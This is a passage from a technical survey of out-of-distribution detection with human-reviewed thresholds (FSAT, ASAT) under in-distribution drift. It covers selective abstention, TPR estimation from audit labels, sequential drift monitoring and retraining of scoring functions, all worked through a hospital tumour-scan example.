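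The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works with ordinary conformal p-values because they share a calibration set, which makes them positively dependent. Weighted p-values can lack that property, and *Almost Controlled* (2026) proves that the procedure does not control the false discovery rate in finite samples when it uses them. An operator who corrects for drift by adding weights to an existing pipeline could therefore lose the guarantee of a later step. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) notes that Jin and Candès have a separate selection method for this case.

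### When both classes shift

For a fixed score, FSAT solves the Neyman–Pearson problem of limiting one type of error while minimising the other. Statisticians also study the larger problem of choosing the whole classifier. Its ideal solution depends on the two classes' densities, which are unknown in practice, so early work in the 2000s replaced them with samples from a single, unchanging setting.

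Kalan and colleagues ask what an operator can do with old data after both classes have changed. They assume the operator has a large labelled sample from the old setting and a small one from the new setting, each containing both classes.

1. Find the classifiers that meet the FPR limit on the new OOD scans, up to a small allowance, and that reject nearly as few of the new ID scans as possible.
2. Some of these will have met the limit by luck, because the new sample is small. Use the old OOD scans to screen them, by finding the strictest limit, no lower than α, that at least one of them meets on the old scans. Keep those that meet it.
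3. Among the classifiers left, choose one that does nearly as well as possible on both the old and the new ID scans. If there is none, choose the one that does best on the new ID scans.

The procedure needs no advance knowledge of how similar the old and new settings are. Its error bounds can be tighter than those for the new data alone if the old data are informative, and are of the same order if the old data are misleading. When only the ID class has shifted, the old and new OOD samples count together towards the FPR bound. This agrees with the FSAT conclusion that the hospital should keep its old OOD labels after ID drift.

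Kalan and colleagues tested the procedure on detecting heavy rain, using data from one location to help at another. They had 40 labelled samples per class at the new location, 50 to 950 per class at the old one, and a 10% limit on the type I error. Over ten trials with a helpful old location, the procedure kept that error close to the limit. Training on the new data alone exceeded the limit by more and made more errors on the other class. When the old location was unhelpful, the procedure did about as well as training on the new data alone.

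The theorem does not cover an experiment with only 40 new samples of the limited class. It requires the allowance for sampling error to be at most 7/16 of the limit, which takes more than 15,000 such samples with the paper's constants and 80% confidence. Even then, the theorem bounds a smooth substitute for the error rate, and the bound is the limit plus twice the allowance. The results are encouraging evidence that old data can help after a shift, but they give no guarantee to a hospital with 40 recent tumour scans.

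The method also assumes one change between two fixed settings. If the ID scores keep shifting, the new sample starts to go out of date while the doctor is still labelling it. Because the procedure trains a new classifier, part of any gain comes from a change in the score rather than from moving the threshold.

### Limiting both errors by abstaining

If the two classes overlap too much, no single threshold can keep both the false positive rate and the false negative rate low. In the simulation, the two rates before the drift are equal at 9.5%, with a threshold of 0.25. After the drift, they are equal at 10.6%. An operator who wants both below 5% has to let the detector leave some scans undecided.

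Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, do this with two thresholds. The detector accepts a scan that scores above the upper threshold u and labels it OOD if it scores at or below the lower threshold ℓ. Between the two it makes no decision. The limits apply to selective error rates, which count only the scans that receive a decision:

selective OOD error = P(score > u) / [ P(score > u) + P(score ≤ ℓ) ], among OOD scans

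selective ID error = P(score ≤ ℓ) / [ P(score > u) + P(score ≤ ℓ) ], among ID scans

The denominators prevent a detector from getting a low error rate just by making few decisions. The aim is to leave as few scans undecided as possible while staying within both limits.

FSAT already abstains in one sense, because a doctor reads every scan it rejects. A rejected ID scan takes up the doctor's time but does not get a wrong label. The second threshold matters when the system also acts on the OOD label without a doctor's review, for example by sending the patient straight to a tumour clinic. The doctor would then read only the scans between the two thresholds, apart from audits.

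In the running example, the best pair of thresholds follows from the two normal distributions. In the table, both limits are 5% and the OOD distribution stays fixed.

| Mean ID score | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Scans left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | −1.36 | 1.86 | 14% |
| 5 | −1.96 | 1.96 | 18% |
| 3 | −4.63 | 2.63 | 43% |
| 0 | −10.4 | 5.4 | 91% |

Both selective errors are 5% in every row. The drift affects only the last column, which shows the scans that the doctor has to read. Abstaining keeps the automatic decisions reliable, but it doesn't recover the lost ability to tell the two classes apart.

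The operator can get the results in these rows only by recalibrating after each drift. If the hospital keeps the thresholds at −1.36 and 1.86 when the ID mean falls to 5, the selective OOD error stays at 5% but the selective ID error rises to 6.6%. Rava and Gang prove that both error limits hold with a chosen probability if the score distribution within each class stays fixed. The OOD share can change freely because the guarantee treats each class separately, but both ID drift and OOD drift violate the fixed-distribution assumption.

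Their calibration needs labelled scans from both classes that played no part in training the score. For each candidate pair of thresholds, it counts the errors e and correct decisions k in each class and computes

B(e, k) = (1/α) ∫₀^α (r/α)^e × ((1 − r)/(1 − α))^k dr

The integral contains the likelihood of the counts if the true error rate is r, divided by their likelihood if it is exactly α. A large value of B is evidence that the true rate is below α. A pair passes if B exceeds a critical value in both classes. With a 5% limit and a 5% chance that either guarantee fails, 105 correct decisions and no errors would always be enough for a class to pass. The final rule combines the highest lower threshold and the lowest upper threshold among the passing pairs, or uses one common threshold if the two would cross. Rava and Gang show that searching all the pairs does not weaken the guarantee.

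This strictness leaves more scans undecided than the ideal thresholds would. In simulations with 10% limits, 500 calibration samples per class and class means three standard deviations apart, the method left 1.7% of cases undecided, while the ideal thresholds would have decided every case. With the means two standard deviations apart, the method left 42% undecided and the ideal thresholds 19%. A drift that reduced the separation from three to two would therefore raise the share of cases left to the doctor from 1.7% to 42%, even after a full recalibration. The method is more cautious than it needs to be, since at least one of the limits was broken in no more than 0.5% of repetitions, when 5% was allowed.

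Overlap can also be severe in real data. Rava and Gang applied the method to COMPAS, a dataset used to study predictions of reoffending. On average, it left 36% of people undecided with both limits at 30%, 64% at 25%, and 96% at 20%.

A hospital using this method would have to collect a fresh calibration sample after every drift in either class. If 2.5% of inputs are OOD, finding 500 OOD scans takes about 20,000 inputs, and the doctor has to label enough of those inputs to find them.

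## How the loss can be noticed

FSAT's alarm for changed conditions depends on the FPR, which ID drift leaves unchanged, so the drift does not trigger it. But the hospital's records already contain the labels needed to estimate the TPR.

### The alarm in FSAT

Vishwakarma and colleagues treat the OOD distribution as changed when

FPR_est(λ_prev) − ψ > α

Here λ_prev is the threshold from the previous step, and the system computes the estimate and the margin ψ from the labelled OOD scans in its window. In the running example, with 10,000 OOD labels, the margin is 1.09 percentage points, so the estimate must exceed 6.09%.

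This inequality doesn't use ID scores, so ID drift doesn't change the chance of an alarm. False alarms still happen, because the estimate can be too high by chance. If the proven margin is used, every label is kept, and the true FPR stays within the limit, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most δ, or 20%.

The rule as written is hard to reconcile with the rest of the algorithm. FSAT recomputes the threshold after every scan, so the estimate at λ_prev was at most α − ψ, or 3.91%, one step earlier. One new label can raise it by at most about 0.05 points, far too little to reach 6.09%. The experiments did detect OOD drift, so the code presumably checks a threshold that has been in place for longer. ID drift would not trigger that check either.

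ASAT estimates the TPR from ID examples from before deployment, so its estimate would not reflect the drift either. Yamada and colleagues note that the estimate is constant over time for a given score and threshold. It would stay at 83.6% even if the true TPR fell to 5%.

### A TPR estimate from the existing labels

The weights in the FPR estimate, 1 for a rejected scan and 1/p for an audited one, also work for ID scans. The published method does not include the resulting TPR estimate, but it follows from the way the method collects labels:

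TPR_est(λ) = (total weight of labelled ID scans scoring above λ) ÷ (total weight of all labelled ID scans)

In the earlier example of ten labelled scans, the rejected ID scan now has weight 1 and the audited one has weight 5, so the estimated TPR at a threshold of 2 is 5/6, or 83%. The estimate is this close to the true value by luck, because it uses only two scans.

To find the variance, let T be the true TPR and W a scan's weight, which is zero if nobody labels the scan. The error in the estimate is approximately the average, over all ID scans, of W × (1 − T) for accepted scans and −W × T for rejected ones. This averages to zero. Its mean square is

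V = T × p × (1/p)² × (1 − T)² + (1 − T) × T² = T(1 − T) × [ (1 − T)/p + T ]

With n ID scans, the variance of the estimate is about V/n. If the doctor labelled every scan, p would be 1 and V would be T(1 − T), the usual variance of a proportion. When p is 20%, V is 0.226 before the simulated drift and 0.282 after it.

Suppose the operator compares a window of scans from before the drift with one from after it, using a two-sided 5% test, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 83.6% to 80.4%. Each window needs

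n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.226 + 0.282) / 0.0327² ≈ 3,700 ID inputs

At an OOD share of 20%, each window needs about 4,650 inputs in total. If the earlier window is very long, its sampling error is negligible, and about 2,100 ID inputs after the drift are enough. Larger drifts are much easier to detect. If the ID mean falls to 3 and the TPR to 64%, each window needs only about 160 ID inputs.

Both windows should use the same λ in the formula, even if the detector's threshold moved between them. Otherwise the slow gain in TPR as the margin narrows could hide part of the drift.

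### Counting the accepted scans

The operator can do better without any more labels. The system knows how many scans it accepted, and nearly all of them are ID. Audits are needed only to estimate how many are not. If the system accepts A scans, audits find B of those to be OOD, and the doctor finds R ID scans among the rejected ones, then

TPR_est = (A − B/p) ÷ (A − B/p + R)

In the running example, the system accepts 679 of 1,000 scans. Audits will on average find 2 OOD scans among these, which scales up to an estimated 10 OOD scans and leaves 669 ID scans. The doctor finds another 131 ID scans among the rejected ones, so the estimated true positive rate is 669/800, or 83.6%.

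The random choice of which scans to audit adds noise through the ID scans in the weighted version, but only through the few accepted OOD scans in the counting version. The table shows how many ID inputs each window needs to detect the simulated drift.

| Audit probability p | Weighted estimate | Counting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,580 | 2,270 |
| 10% | 5,670 | 2,210 |
| 20% | 3,720 | 2,180 |
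| 100% | 2,160 | 2,160 |

If p is zero, the weighted estimate fails because the only labelled ID scans are rejected ones, so the estimated TPR is zero whatever its true value. The counting estimate can still work if the operator assumes an FPR and uses it to infer the number of accepted OOD scans from the number of rejected ones. But the operator couldn't tell from the data if the assumed FPR was wrong. If OOD drift had raised the FPR to 30% and the operator still assumed 5%, the estimated TPR would be 84.7% instead of 83.6%, an error about a third the size of the fall the operator is trying to detect.

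Either estimate can also be calculated for one group of patients. In the earlier example of drift among patients over 80, detecting the change in the average TPR takes about 1,300 ID scans per window. A few dozen scans from patients over 80 would be enough to detect the change in that group's TPR, but the operator has to think of separating patients by age.

### Rejections and workload

A hospital may prefer to watch figures it already reports, such as the share of scans that go to the doctor. The next table shows what happens to these figures under the simulated ID drift and under a rise in the OOD share from 20% to 23.3%.

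| | Before | After ID drift | After rise in OOD share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans rejected | 32.1% | 34.7% | 34.7% |
| Scans labelled, including audits | 45.7% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| ID share of rejected scans | 41% | 45% | 36% |
| Rejected ID scans per 1,000 inputs | 131 | 157 | 125 |
| Rejected OOD scans per 1,000 inputs | 190 | 190 | 222 |

The rejection rate rises by the same amount in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. The labelling load adds no information, because it equals p + (1 − p) × the rejection rate. The ID share of rejected scans does distinguish the two cases. When more scans are rejected, the ID scores have probably drifted if a larger share of the rejected scans are ID, and the OOD share has probably risen if a smaller share are ID.

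The last two rows show this more directly. ID drift raises the number of rejected ID scans and leaves rejected OOD scans unchanged. A higher OOD share raises the number of rejected OOD scans and slightly lowers that of rejected ID scans. An operator needs both counts, because a fall in the OOD share to 4% would also produce 157 rejected ID scans per thousand, but rejected OOD scans would drop from 190 to 38.

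These combinations work only if the threshold stays fixed. Suppose the OOD mean rises by half a unit and FSAT raises its threshold from 1.58 to 2.08 to restore the 5% FPR. The TPR falls to 80.4%, and every figure in the table is the same as after ID drift. To tell the two cases apart, the operator has to check whether the threshold has moved or calculate the TPR at the old threshold.

The rejection rate is the simplest figure, but it is also slower to show the loss than the TPR estimate. Under the same test conditions, detecting a change in the rejection rate from 32.1% to 34.7% takes about 5,100 inputs per window, compared with about 2,700 for the counting estimate of the TPR. Detecting the loss from the number of rejected ID scans per thousand inputs takes about 2,800, which makes that number a good routine indicator for a hospital that doesn't want to estimate the TPR.

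### Checking after every scan

These sample sizes apply to a single comparison planned in advance. Repeated checks need a wider margin, as FSAT's threshold updates do. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) demonstrates this with simulated coin tosses. The error rate of a standard bound stayed within the allowed 10% when the bound was checked once, but soon exceeded 10% when it was checked repeatedly as the data arrived. Dividing the allowed error among the checks restored the guarantee but made the bounds much wider.

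Their own test monitors a model's risk, meaning its average loss, and allows continuous checking. It works as follows.

1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1 and a tolerance for how much the average loss may rise.
2. Use a labelled sample from normal conditions to calculate an upper confidence bound on the normal risk.
3. After each new labelled input, calculate a lower confidence bound on the average risk since monitoring began. This bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, like FSAT's margin.
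4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. With a suitable lower bound, the guarantee holds even if the data keep drifting. The labels can arrive late, and not every input needs one.

Whether the test detects ID drift depends on which loss the hospital monitors. The classifier's error on accepted scans may not change, because the classifier can remain accurate on those scans while the detector rejects more of the others. A better choice is a loss of 1 when the detector rejects an ID scan and 0 otherwise. This loss is known for every input even without audits, because the doctor labels every rejected scan and an accepted scan has a loss of 0 whatever its label. The simulated drift raises the average loss from 13.1% to 15.7%.

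That rise of 2.6 points is small for this kind of test. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas with 1,000 labelled points from normal conditions, the allowance for sampling error in the normal risk alone was about 2.5 points. They also treated a 5-point loss of accuracy as the smallest that mattered, so the simulated drift would count as harmless by that standard. If the ID mean fell to 3, the average loss would rise by 16 points, which would be much easier to detect.

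The tolerance is useful because many visible changes do little harm. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the test distinguished such changes from those that raised the classifier's error by 10 points. Of three distortions, only shifting and deforming the digit consistently raised the error that much, although this distortion arguably looks the mildest to a person.

The test averages the loss over the whole monitoring period, so a long period without drift delays the alarm. If the drift begins after 50,000 inputs, the average has risen by only about 0.4 points 10,000 inputs later. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them does, but this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has an error probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 1/δ steps, or 20 steps when δ is 5%. Guaranteeing an average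 of 100,000 steps would require a δ of 0.001%, and such strict tests take longer to detect a real change.

The delay also depends on the size of the drift. For the same problem of harmful shifts, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay depends inversely on the increase in expected loss.

### Monitoring without new labels

Correct answers sometimes arrive too late to be useful. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict where the main model makes large errors. Using labelled data from before deployment, they choose a cut-off for the predicted error that separates large errors from small ones reasonably well. They then monitor the share of new inputs above the cut-off, subtracting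 the share that were false discoveries in the labelled data.

The second model does not have to predict error accurately. In tests on four tabular datasets, it explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in error, yet the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its detections were false. Monitoring the average predicted error detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its detections were false. On US census data, where the shifts were natural differences between states and years, the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, while monitoring the average detected 1%.

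The guarantee on false alarms requires that false discoveries do not become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. In the hospital, a change in the OOD share could violate this requirement. Suppose the operator used rejection by the detector as the sign of a likely error, where an error means rejecting an ID scan. Before any change, OOD scans account for 19 points of the 32.1% rejection rate, and ID scans account for the other 13.1. If the OOD share rises to 23.3%, the rejection rate becomes 34.7%. After subtracting the old 19 points, the operator would conclude that rejected ID scans had risen to 15.7% of all scans, although they had fallen to 12.5%.

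This crude sign would fail the calibration in the paper's experiments, which allowed at most 20% false discoveries, because 59% of the rejected scans are OOD. A usable second model would have to tell rejected ID scans from rejected OOD ones, which the detector's score fails to do. If a model could do this reliably, the hospital might do better to use it in the detector.

Other methods that don't need labels assume a particular kind of change. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) looks for changes in the shares of the classes while the inputs within each class stay the same. A rise in the OOD share fits this description, but a fall in the scores of ID scans does not. Under this assumption, a 34.7% rejection rate would give an estimated OOD share of 23.3%, even if ID drift were the true cause. The method could suit one form of ID drift, in which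 the mix of healthy and Alzheimer's patients changes but each group's scans look the same as before.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A more recent method uses a small number of labels to correct a model's guesses about the rest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the average loss at each step as

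estimated risk = η × (loss on unlabelled inputs, using guessed labels) + (loss on labelled inputs, using true labels) − η × (loss on labelled inputs, using guessed labels)

Each loss is an average over the inputs it covers. The last term cancels the bias of the first, so the estimate is right on average however poor the guesses are. The factor η sets the weight given to the guesses. Zhang and colleagues choose η from past data to reduce the estimate's variance, then apply the same kind of test as Podkopaev and Ramdas. They argue that methods without labels usually need many samples and depend on assumptions that are difficult to check.

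In their experiments, each step supplied one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. When they gradually added noise to photographs, the true risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only labelled inputs raised one at step 800. A method without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. For a language model answering questions, the risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with their method and 530 with the labelled-only test. Better guesses brought the average alarm time from 509 steps with the weakest labelling model to 450 with the strongest, though all these gains were modest compared with the total delay.

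The method requires the labelled inputs to be a random sample of the stream, but most of FSAT's labels belong to rejected scans. The hospital also has little need for guessed labels while the doctor reads every rejected scan, since the loss for rejecting an ID scan is already known. The method would be useful if the doctor had time to read only a random sample of the rejected scans. The counting estimate above is similar in that it first counts every accepted scan as ID, then uses the audits to correct the total.

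### Betting that the scores have changed

Conformal test martingales look for any departure from a stable stream. They can be understood as a series of bets that would be fair if nothing had changed. Suppose an operator knows that the detector used to reject 16.35% of ID scans and begins with a capital of 1. After each labelled ID scan, the operator multiplies the capital by 1.20 if the detector rejected the scan and by 0.961 if it accepted it. Without drift, the average multiplier is

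0.1635 × 1.20 + 0.8365 × 0.961 = 1.00

If nothing has changed, the game is fair and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is good evidence of a change. After the simulated drift, rejections are more frequent and the capital grows by about 0.37% per scan, so it takes about 800 labelled ID scans to reach 20. A real monitor would usually be slower, because these bets suit this drift and start exactly when it does.

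A conformal martingale doesn't require the old rejection rate. It ranks each new score among the earlier ones to get a p-value and bets against the p-values being evenly spread. To apply one to ID drift, the operator needs a sample in which every ID scan has the same chance of being included. The doctor labels rejected scans more often than accepted ones, so the operator keeps each rejected ID scan only with probability p. A change in the OOD share then has no effect on the bets. With p at 20%, collecting 800 ID scans this way takes about 5,000 inputs.

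The operator could instead use the scores of all incoming scans, which would require no labels, but then a higher OOD share could also cause an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas criticise these martingales more generally for reacting to harmless changes. Even with ID scans alone, a drift that raised the TPR could cause an alarm.

*WATCH* (2025) develops weighted conformal martingales for such problems. They are meant to adapt to mild shifts, detect harmful ones quickly and identify the cause. This could help a hospital tell whether a shift comes from a new scanner or a new group of patients. But adapting to mild shifts carries a risk here, because even the small simulated drift noticeably lowers the TPR. A monitor could adapt to each of a series of such drifts while the detector rejected more and more ID scans, so the operator would still need to track the TPR.

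## What changing the scoring function can recover

After ID drift, moving the threshold can only trade one kind of error for the other. A new score can reduce both, because it can use information in the scan that the old score leaves out. How much it can reduce them depends on how much the ID and OOD scans themselves overlap after the drift.

### The limit on power

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, identifies the best detector at a given FPR. As *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) sets out, that detector depends on the ratio of two probability densities:

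L(x) = p_ID(x) / p_OOD(x)

Here p_ID is the density of ID scans after the drift, and p_OOD is the density of OOD scans. The best detector accepts a scan when L(x) exceeds a constant η, chosen so that the FPR equals α.

*Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) gives a short proof that compares the best detector with any other detector whose FPR is at most α. The ID probability is more than η times the OOD probability among the scans that only the best detector accepts, and at most η times among those that only the other detector accepts. Since the best detector has an FPR of exactly α, the other detector cannot accept a larger share of OOD scans, so its TPR cannot be higher.

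The lemma also gives a simple upper bound. For any detector, TPR minus FPR is the difference between the probabilities that the ID and OOD distributions assign to the accepted scans. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest such difference over all possible sets of scans, so

TPR ≤ α + TV

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) uses this distance to show that every test makes errors unless the two distributions have essentially no overlap.

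For two normal distributions with equal spread, TV is 2Φ(d′/2) − 1. The table applies this formula to the scores in the running example, with α at 5%.

| Mean ID score | TV between the scores | Upper bound on TPR | Best TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 81.1% | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| 5 | 78.9% | 83.9% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 68.3% | 73.3% | 63.9% |
| 0 | 46.8% | 51.8% | 34.7% |
| −5 | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The bound is exact only at the threshold where the two densities are equal. Before the drift, that threshold is 0.25, which gives an FPR of 9.5%.

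The last column shows what FSAT's threshold achieves with unlimited OOD labels, and no other rule based on the same score can do better. For these distributions before the drift, the density ratio at score s is exp(0.656 × (s − 0.25)). This ratio rises with s, so accepting the highest scores is the same as accepting the highest ratios.

A single threshold is not quite optimal when the ID and OOD scores have unequal spreads. If the standard deviation of the ID scores doubles to 8, extremely low scores also become more likely to be ID than OOD. The best rule then accepts scans with scores below about −18.6 or above about 1.6, but it raises the TPR by less than 0.1 points over a single threshold.

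### Information the score leaves out

The limits in the table apply only to detectors that use the score alone. Two scans with the same score can look quite different, so positives and negatives may overlap less in the full scans than in their scores.

Suppose the ID mean has fallen to 3, which puts the TPR at 64%. Each scan also provides a second measurement, such as how alike the two halves of the brain look. Within each class this measurement is normally distributed and independent of the score. If its ID and OOD means are 1.7 standard deviations apart, the best weighted sum of the two measurements separates the classes by

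√(2² + 1.7²) = 2.62 standard deviations

The detector had this same separation before any drift, so the TPR returns to about 84%. After the small simulated drift, a second measurement with a separation of 0.8 would be enough.

A real classifier may not retain such information. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. With dogs as the OOD class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 54%. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two had similar features. No new score computed from those features could separate them well, so the developer would have to retrain the network.

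Li and colleagues ran larger tests on four networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features to estimate how well any feature-based detector could do. Even this classifier made many errors on the harder OOD sets. They call these errors irreducible, but a nonlinear score might remove some of them.

Other errors came from a poor choice of features. Keeping only the feature directions most useful against a particular OOD set raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the useful directions differed between OOD sets. With one network, keeping the 32 directions chosen to detect one set worsened detection of two others.

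A developer therefore needs OOD examples to find the best score. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) similarly notes that the density ratio is the ideal score but requires an OOD density, which is hard to obtain. A deployed detector with human review has an advantage because the doctor keeps labelling OOD scans.

### How ASAT learns a new score

ASAT uses those labels to train new scores during deployment. It starts with an existing score and FSAT's threshold step, then repeats the following procedure.

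1. Wait until the doctor has found enough new OOD scans. In the stationary experiments, this number was 100 at first, then 500, and later 1,000.
2. Train a new score on all the labelled OOD scans and a fixed set of ID examples from before deployment.
3. Discard the threshold found during training and calculate a safe one for the new score.
4. Keep the new score only if its estimated TPR is clearly higher than that of the old one.

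A small two-layer network computes the new score from the classifier's features. The classifier does not change, so ASAT cannot recover information that those features lack.

Ideally, training would maximise the TPR while keeping the FPR within the limit. But both rates are counts of scans above a threshold, and a tiny change to the network usually leaves the counts the same. Training by small steps then has no direction to follow. ASAT replaces each count with a smooth function:

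σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κz))

Here z is the score minus the threshold, and κ is 50 in the experiments. A scan that scores 0.1 above the threshold counts as 0.993, one that scores 0.02 above it as 0.73, and one at the threshold as 0.5. ASAT then chooses the network and a provisional threshold to minimise

−(smoothed TPR) + β × (smoothed FPR)

The smoothed FPR uses the same weights as FSAT. The factor β, set to 1.5, is a fixed penalty on false positives and does not enforce the 5% limit. In the running example before the drift, exact minimisation would put the threshold at 0.87, where the density ratio equals β. The FPR there is 7.1%, so ASAT has to discard the provisional threshold.

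Another drawback of this choice is that the objective rewards separation around the provisional threshold, while the safe threshold is usually stricter. Scans above the provisional threshold may all get nearly full credit, so training may do little to improve their ranking.

The model-selection test requires

TPR_est(new) − 2ζ > TPR_est(old), with ζ = √( log(2/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of ID examples. With δ at 20%, the new score must appear about 3 points better if there are 10,000 examples, and almost 10 points better if there are 1,000. The formula for ζ assumes that the score is independent of the examples used to test it, but ASAT trains the score on the same ID set. The test may therefore favour new scores more than the margin suggests.

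### Results on CIFAR-10

Yamada and colleagues tested ASAT with a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD images came either from CIFAR-100 alone or from a mixture of CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and Places365. They set the OOD share to 20%, the audit probability to 20% and the FPR limit to 5%, and ran each experiment five times. The initial score was either energy or nearest-neighbour distance.

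In all four combinations, a threshold set for 95% TPR gave a very high FPR, while FSAT and ASAT kept the FPR below 5%. ASAT had a lower TPR than FSAT at first because of its wider confidence margin, but it later exceeded the highest TPR that FSAT could have reached with the original score.

The gain was largest when the initial score was energy, for which Yamada and colleagues report "over a 40% improvement in TPR". They don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. From a TPR of 30%, a 40-point increase would give 70%, while a 40% relative increase would give 42%. Either way, the gain is much larger than the few points FSAT can recover as its margin narrows, but energy was also a weak starting point for these images.

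ASAT's TPR approached that of a reference score trained in advance on independent ID and OOD samples. This suggests that labels collected during deployment work nearly as well as independent samples for training the score. But the reference used the same training objective as ASAT, so its TPR may fall short of the limit set by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

Another comparison used an ordinary classifier trained to label images as ID or OOD, with the same amount of data and a network of the same size. Its FPR went well above 5%. Because the classifier had no adjustable threshold, the comparison mostly shows the value of calibration. The same classifier with a calibrated threshold might have matched ASAT.

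The way the experiments measured the FPR could also hide small violations. In the stationary runs, the reported rate covered all inputs since the start, including the early period when the detector accepted nothing. If the detector accepts nothing for 2,500 inputs and then has an FPR of 5.2%, the reported rate after 50,000 inputs is only 4.9%.

A learned score can also become too specialised. In one experiment, the OOD images switched from Places365 to CIFAR-100 at input 50,000. Just after the switch, ASAT exceeded the FPR limit by more than FSAT did, because it had trained its score on the earlier images. It recovered quickly and had a higher TPR than FSAT before and after the switch. The initial violation fits Li and colleagues' finding that the best features for one OOD set can be poor for another.

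### Why every new score needs a new threshold

A threshold is valid only for the score it was calculated for. If a new score is twice the old one, it ranks every scan in the same order, but the mean OOD score becomes −10 and the standard deviation becomes 8. At the old threshold of 1.58, the FPR is then 7.4% instead of 5%. Doubling the threshold to 3.16 restores the original decisions. A network that also changes the ranking needs full recalibration.

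The system can calculate new scores for all the OOD scans the doctor has already labelled, and the scans' weights remain valid. But ASAT trained the new score on those same scans. Suppose the network learned to place all of them below some threshold, while 8% of new OOD scans score above it. The estimated FPR at that threshold would be zero, but the true FPR would be 8%.

To avoid this problem, Yamada and colleagues analyse a variant with delayed deployment. After training, the new score runs in the background while the system still uses the old one for decisions. The system calibrates the new score using only OOD scans labelled after that score was trained. Once a threshold meets the limit with the confidence margin included, the system switches to the new score.

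The proof of FPR control applies to this variant. The experiments used a different version that calibrated each score on all past OOD labels, including those used to train it, and deployed it immediately. They also used a narrower margin than the one in the proof. The results are encouraging, but they come from a procedure the proof does not cover. Yamada and colleagues do not explain why reusing the training scans worked so well. One possible reason is that a small network on fixed features cannot memorise many scans.

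The guarantee would require about 29,000 OOD labels after training for even the first new score, given the proven margin, δ at 20% and a grid of 1,000 thresholds. If 20% of inputs are OOD, that is nearly 150,000 inputs. With the experimental margin, the ASAT simulation described earlier needed only about 500.

While a new score awaits calibration, the old score keeps the FPR within the limit, provided the OOD scores have not drifted. The TPR stays low, so the doctor has extra work. The early retraining schedule would also need to change, because if ASAT trains a new score after every 100 OOD labels and each score needs 500 for calibration, several scores would be awaiting calibration at once.

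### Training on old in-distribution data

ID drift causes a more basic problem for ASAT, because ASAT uses the same fixed ID set to train a score and to decide whether to keep that score. Yamada and colleagues changed only the OOD images in their drift experiments, so they did not measure how ID drift affects the TPR.

Suppose each scan has two measurements, contrast and symmetry. Within each class, they are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Both average 0 among OOD scans, while among ID scans contrast averages 2.5 and symmetry averages 2. A change in the patients then lowers the average contrast of ID scans to 0.5 and leaves everything else the same.

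The best score is a weighted sum of the measurements, with each weight proportional to that measurement's ID average. The table compares the best score for the old ID data with the best score for the new ID data, both at an FPR of 5%.

| Score | Contrast weight | Symmetry weight | TPR on old ID data | TPR on new ID data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best before the drift | 2.5 | 2 | 94% | 50% |
| Best after the drift | 0.5 | 2 | 82% | 66% |

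Replacing the score would recover 16 points of TPR. But ASAT would keep training its score for the old data, however many OOD labels it collected. Even if it found the better score, the selection test would reject it because its 82% is lower than the current score's 94%.

ASAT can still help by accident if the original score was poor, because a score trained on old ID data may also separate the new ID scans from OOD inputs better. The experiments do not show how often this happens. The retrained score could just as well rely more on a feature that later drifts.

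### Refreshing the in-distribution sample

The doctor's recent labels could replace the old ID set. The weighted TPR estimate from the previous section also works for a score created after the scans arrived, because a scan's weight depends only on what the detector did when that scan arrived. The operator would use this estimate in the selection test and a smoothed version of it in training. Yamada and colleagues did not test this change to ASAT.

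Unequal weights make the sample less informative. If the current TPR is T, a weighted sample from n ID inputs is worth roughly

n / (1 − T + T/p)

fully labelled ID inputs. After the simulated drift, with T at 80.4% and p at 20%, the denominator is 4.2. Matching a clean set of 10,000 ID examples would take about 42,000 ID inputs, or 53,000 inputs in total at an OOD share of 20%. The doctor would label about 15,000 of these ID scans, all of which FSAT already requires.

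The operator would also need separate windows for the two classes, because ID drift makes only the ID labels outdated. A short ID window follows the drift more closely but gives the network fewer training examples.

Two other parts of ASAT would have to change. New OOD labels currently trigger retraining, and at an OOD share of 2.5%, collecting 1,000 of them takes at least 40,000 inputs. A fall in the estimated TPR would be a better trigger for ID drift. The selection test would need a new margin, because the current one assumes independent, equally weighted ID examples.

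These changes would not weaken the FPR guarantee of delayed deployment. Its proof requires the operator to fix the new score before the calibration scans arrive, but does not depend on how the score was trained.

### Tracking both classes without labels

The adaptive method of Lee and colleagues tracks ID and OOD images with two prototypes for each of several network layers. One prototype is the average feature vector for ID images, and the other is the average for OOD images.

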